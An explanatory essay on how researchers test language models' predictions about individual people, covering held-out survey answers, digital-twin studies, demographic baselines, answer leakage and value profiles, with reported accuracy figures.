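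OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, temporary notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or others. ChatGPT uses these notes in later conversations. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI does not say who or what gave these scores, or whether "factuality" means agreement with the conversation or with the user's actual state. A note that a user asked about methods of suicide could match the conversation but mislead about the user's state if the user was researching a crime novel.

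To test whether such notes are true of the user, a clinician would need to interview the person soon after the conversation, without having seen the note. A separate assessment by a second clinician would let researchers measure how reliable the diagnosis is. If both clinicians only read the chat, the same ambiguous sentence could mislead them both, and the usual methods for combining imperfect raters would count their shared mistake as evidence.

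## Predicting answers that the model has not seen

Clinical interviews are expensive, but many of a model's beliefs about its user can be tested without one. Researchers can give the model some of what a person has said, hide the person's other answers or choices, and count how often the model predicts these *held-out answers* correctly. They check each prediction against the person's own answer, so nobody has to judge whether a profile sounds right.

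Suppose a woman has answered 100 survey questions. Researchers put 80 of her answers into a prompt, add one of the other 20 questions, and ask the model which option she chose. They do this for all 20 questions and for many other people. If they also train a model to make these predictions, they need to leave some people out of the training altogether, or the model may memorise them.

### Two-hour interviews

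*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of this kind. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories, families, work and political views, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behaviour, and answered them again two weeks later. GPT-4o read each transcript and predicted how that person would answer the questions.

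GPT-4o matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants repeated 81.25% of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, the model scored 0.71.

Even the normalised figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 on 150 of the questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

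| Information about the person | Answers matched | Divided by retest | Share of the gap between the top and bottom rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer to each question) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

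Giving everyone the most common answer already yields a normalised accuracy of 75%, so a score of 87% is less impressive than it sounds. But the interview closed half of the gap between that baseline and 100%, while demographics barely reduced it, so the model had learned something about individuals.

When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%, so the predictions depended much more on the content of people's answers than on their wording.

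Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. The interviews are not public, which limits how far outsiders can check the results.

### Keeping the answers out of the input

Predicting a hidden answer is a fair test only if the material given to the model doesn't already contain that answer. Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairs of GSS and interview questions, first with a language model and then by hand. They removed 27 GSS questions that nearly duplicated an interview question, such as one about military service.

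Removing similar questions doesn't remove answers that people give in passing. If someone who is asked about their health says they are too ill to work, they have also answered a question about employment. Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judged that they contained explicit answers to 10.5% of the questions and good grounds for inferring the answers to another 31%. It found explicit answers to about a third of the questions about facts and behaviour, but to only 2% of those about political attitudes and votes.

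On the questions whose answers were neither stated nor implied, predictions from the interview were still 5 percentage points more accurate than those from demographics. However, the same model made the predictions and labelled the transcripts, so it may have used hints that it failed to label.

Another approach is to split the data by time. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used the positions that 5,775 people had taken on the website Debate.org. Language models received the oldest 80% of each person's positions and predicted the newest 20%, which resembles how an assistant would use what it knows about someone. The researchers also removed any visible position whose text similarity to a hidden one was above 0.8 (the maximum is 1). This threshold can miss paraphrases. For example, "Euthanasia should be legal" and "Doctors should let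 patients choose when to die" might score below 0.8, although a person's answer to one largely reveals their answer to the other.

A stricter test hides a whole type of question from the model. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 US adults 500 questions over three sessions. The model could see their answers about demographics, personality, mental abilities and economic preferences. The hidden answers came from classic experiments on errors of judgement and from a study in which people decided whether to buy products at given prices. Participants answered the hidden questions again in a fourth session, at least two weeks later.

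### Digital twins and new questions

Toubia and colleagues used the visible answers to build *digital twins*, language models prompted to answer as a particular person would. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. The twins scored 71.72%, compared with 81.72% for the participants' own second answers and 59.17% for random guessing. Dividing by the participants' score gives a normalised accuracy of 88% for the twins and 72% for random guessing.

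The study didn't include twins built from demographics alone, so it could not show how much the other answers helped. Peng and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, made this comparison in 2025. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share an article or apply for a job.

Twins built from 14 demographic facts had an accuracy of 0.746, almost the same as the 0.748 for twins that had each person's full set of answers. The full set helped more in telling people apart. The correlation across people was 0.197 with the full set, 0.145 with only demographics, and 0.080 with no personal information. The last figure is above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

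The mega-study also showed why the hidden questions should be new to the model as well as missing from its prompt. In a well-known experiment, the twins tended to keep whichever option was preselected, as people do, but they didn't in a newly designed test of the same tendency. In the well-known experiment, they had probably reproduced a published finding from the model's training data.

The answers of Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to those of a model with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). Park and colleagues found the same pattern when Opus 5.5 had only demographics. Its answers matched the uninformed model's 75% of the time and the person's 61% of the time. With the interview and other survey answers, however, the figures were 64% for the uninformed model and 73% for the person.

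The results may differ because of how closely the visible material relates to the hidden questions. Park and colleagues predicted GSS answers from interviews about similar subjects, or from other GSS answers, while Peng and colleagues asked about new situations. Other results from Park and colleagues' study support this explanation. Their participants also played games in which they decided how to divide or invest real money, and the interviews gave grounds for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in predicting these choices was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28.

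### Models given only demographics

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four language models with a table that listed the most common survey answer for each combination of demographic attributes. They built the table from the real answers of half of the respondents, using broader groups where a combination was too rare, and tested it and the models on people from the other half. The models received the same demographic facts, but not the survey answers used to make the table.

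On ten GSS questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied with it, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about 9 percentage points worse. A logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did best, at 62.2%. On 16 questions about values from a survey of 63 countries, the table was right about 39% of the time, and every model was 11 to 22 points worse.

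These results provide little evidence about whether models can understand individuals. A model given only someone's demographics can't do better, on average, than choosing the most common answer among people with those demographics. A perfect model of every group would therefore roughly tie with a good table of those answers. The study tests how accurately the models represent groups, and they represented them poorly on the international questions.

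The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' predictions. Sonnet exaggerated such differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. An assistant with this tendency could correctly infer that its user is conservative and then attribute opinions to them that conservatives don't especially hold. Chen, Zhu and Zheng limit their conclusions to models prompted with demographics and note that richer information could change the results.

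### What each kind of information adds

Malone and colleagues compared how well models predict people's answers from demographics and from their earlier positions. Averaged over nine models, the macro F1 was 50.5 with no information about the person, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with earlier positions and 57.8 with both. Demographics alone provided 5.5 points of the 7.3-point gain, and adding earlier positions contributed only 1.8 more.

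The average combines topics with very different results. Demographics helped most with politics and religion, while earlier positions were much more useful for subjects such as cars and travel. The study's "demographics" also included political and religious ideology, so for some questions the two kinds of information differ little. For example, knowing that someone is an atheist nearly answers whether they believe in God.

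*PRIMEX* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek, 2025) surveyed 858 US residents for their opinions on food and medicine, economic inequality, and what the United States might be like in 2050. Participants also explained some of their opinions in writing and filled in a short questionnaire about their worldview, for example whether they see the world as safe or dangerous. The table shows how often GPT-4o predicted a hidden answer correctly.

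| Information about the person | Hidden questions on the same topics | Hidden questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 42.4% | 39.2% |
| Demographics and some opinions | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| The same, plus worldview | 46.2% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus written explanations but not worldview | 48.1% | 40.2% |
| Everything | 48.3% | 40.7% |

When the visible and hidden questions shared topics, the additional information raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points over demographics alone. Explanations helped most, perhaps because they show which considerations matter to a person. When the visible opinions concerned only food and medicine and the hidden ones concerned the other two topics, the gain was only 1.4 points. The second test used different questions and fewer explanations, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of what the model learned about a person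 applied only to the subjects that person had discussed.

A *value profile* condenses a person's earlier judgements into a short description of their values. For *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote such profiles from people's ratings, and a second model used them to predict other ratings by the same people. The ratings included opinions, moral judgements and decisions about whether a text was hateful. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each kind of information and tested it on people who were not in the training data. They measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions:

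usable information = average of log₂(p with the information / p without it)

Here p is the probability that the predictor assigns to the person's actual answer. If the information raises p from 50% to 60% for every answer, it provides log₂(0.60 / 0.50) = 0.26 bits per answer.

The earlier ratings were the most informative. In the four largest datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the information in those ratings. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor and demographics were more useful than value profiles. This suggests that an assistant can summarise what it has learned about someone in a few readable sentences and keep most of the predictive value. Users can also check and correct such a summary, which is difficult with a long list of ratings.

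### What a prediction shows about the user model

A correct prediction may reflect only normative accuracy, or only knowledge of what *type* of person someone is. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into two groups and gave each group one shared value profile. These two profiles kept 51% of the usable information in the opinion survey and 60% in a dataset about harmful conversations. A predictor can therefore gain much of its advantage from knowing which of two broad groups a person belongs to, and little else about them.

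Researchers can find out how much information a model has about a person beyond their type by comparing its predictions for people in the same group. For example, they could select conservatives in their fifties from one region and test whether the model correctly predicts which of them support the death penalty. A model that relied only on the group would predict the same answer for all of them.

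A correct prediction also doesn't show which internal representation produced it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a man opposes stricter gun laws. It might represent him as conservative, as a hunter or as someone who distrusts the government, or it might have relied on a similar sentence in his interview. These possibilities matter because they lead to different predictions on other subjects. Steering can help distinguish them. If shifting the model's representation of the man's politics changes the prediction, and shifting its representation of his hobbies does not, the prediction probably depends on how the model represents his politics.

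An incorrect prediction is just as ambiguous. The model may not have received enough information, since no set of inputs fully captures a person, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes. Or it may have formed an accurate picture of the person that the prediction task failed to reveal, since asking a model to answer as someone else, like other read-outs, can work poorly.

The format of the question affects the results. On the international questions, Sonnet 4.6 was right 23.6% of the time when it had to name a single answer, and 27.7% of the time when it gave a probability for every option and the researchers took the most probable one. On the GSS questions, reversing the order of the options changed 9.8% of Sonnet's answers, while rerunning the same prompt changed 1.1%.

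*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that many reported failures come from asking chat assistants to play a role. Developers train assistants to be helpful and consistent, so the assistants reproduce less of the variety in how people behave. Kang instead uses *base models*, which have learned to continue human text but have not had this further training.

Some of the twins' errors fit this explanation. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number. Another question described a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. The model may have represented these people's knowledge and fears reasonably well, but still given the answer it estimated to be correct.

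Park and colleagues' results also suggest that prompting can underestimate what a model is able to predict. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, matched 69.0% of GSS answers when prompted with the interviews and other survey answers, and 75.2% from the same information after training on participants' answers. But the training also taught it how people typically answer these questions, so the improvement can't all be attributed to drawing out what the model could already infer about individuals.

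### Held-out answers compared with trait questionnaires

A trait questionnaire is a useful reference only if the trait is real and the questionnaire measures it. Testing a model's predictions against a user's held-out answers doesn't require a theory of traits. If a model predicts that a user will choose the cheaper of two flights, researchers can check the prediction without deciding whether the choice reflects thrift, poverty or indifference to comfort.

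A single answer is less reliable than a trait score, which averages several answers. Participants in Park and colleagues' study changed about a fifth of their GSS answers within two weeks. This inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict their answers, and using more questions doesn't remove that limit.

Held-out answers can also share errors with the information the model received. For example, some people tend to agree with whatever a survey states. A model can learn this habit from the visible answers and use it to predict the hidden ones. Predicting recorded behaviour from an interview would avoid much of this problem.

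Scores on traits and scores on single answers are also hard to compare. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 predict participants' Big Five traits from the interviews and obtained a correlation of 0.83, far above the 0.25 for conscientiousness in Zhu and colleagues' study. But as Peng and colleagues point out, the original study calculated correlations within each person, so a model could do well by knowing which traits people usually rate highest. In the revised study, demographics alone gave a correlation of 0.73, but the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. The interview reduced the error to 0.57 and survey answers reduced it to 0.49, so the models learned something about individuals' personalities, but much less than a correlation of 0.83 suggests.

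Held-out answers cover only what researchers asked. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes agreement on surveys and tasks as a deliberately narrow aspect of resembling a person, and notes that this agreement doesn't test longer interactions or the judgement of people who know that person well. A trait is meant to apply more widely. For example, someone's extraversion should help to predict their behaviour in situations that no survey has covered. Held-out answers can test whether it does.

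The most useful answers to hide from an assistant would be about the choices it makes for its users. Most of the questions in these studies were about politics, values, money or judgement, and a model could predict those answers well without being able to predict whether someone wants a short reply or a detailed explanation. Researchers could test this by showing users pairs of replies, recording which one they prefer, and having the model predict some of those choices without seeing them.
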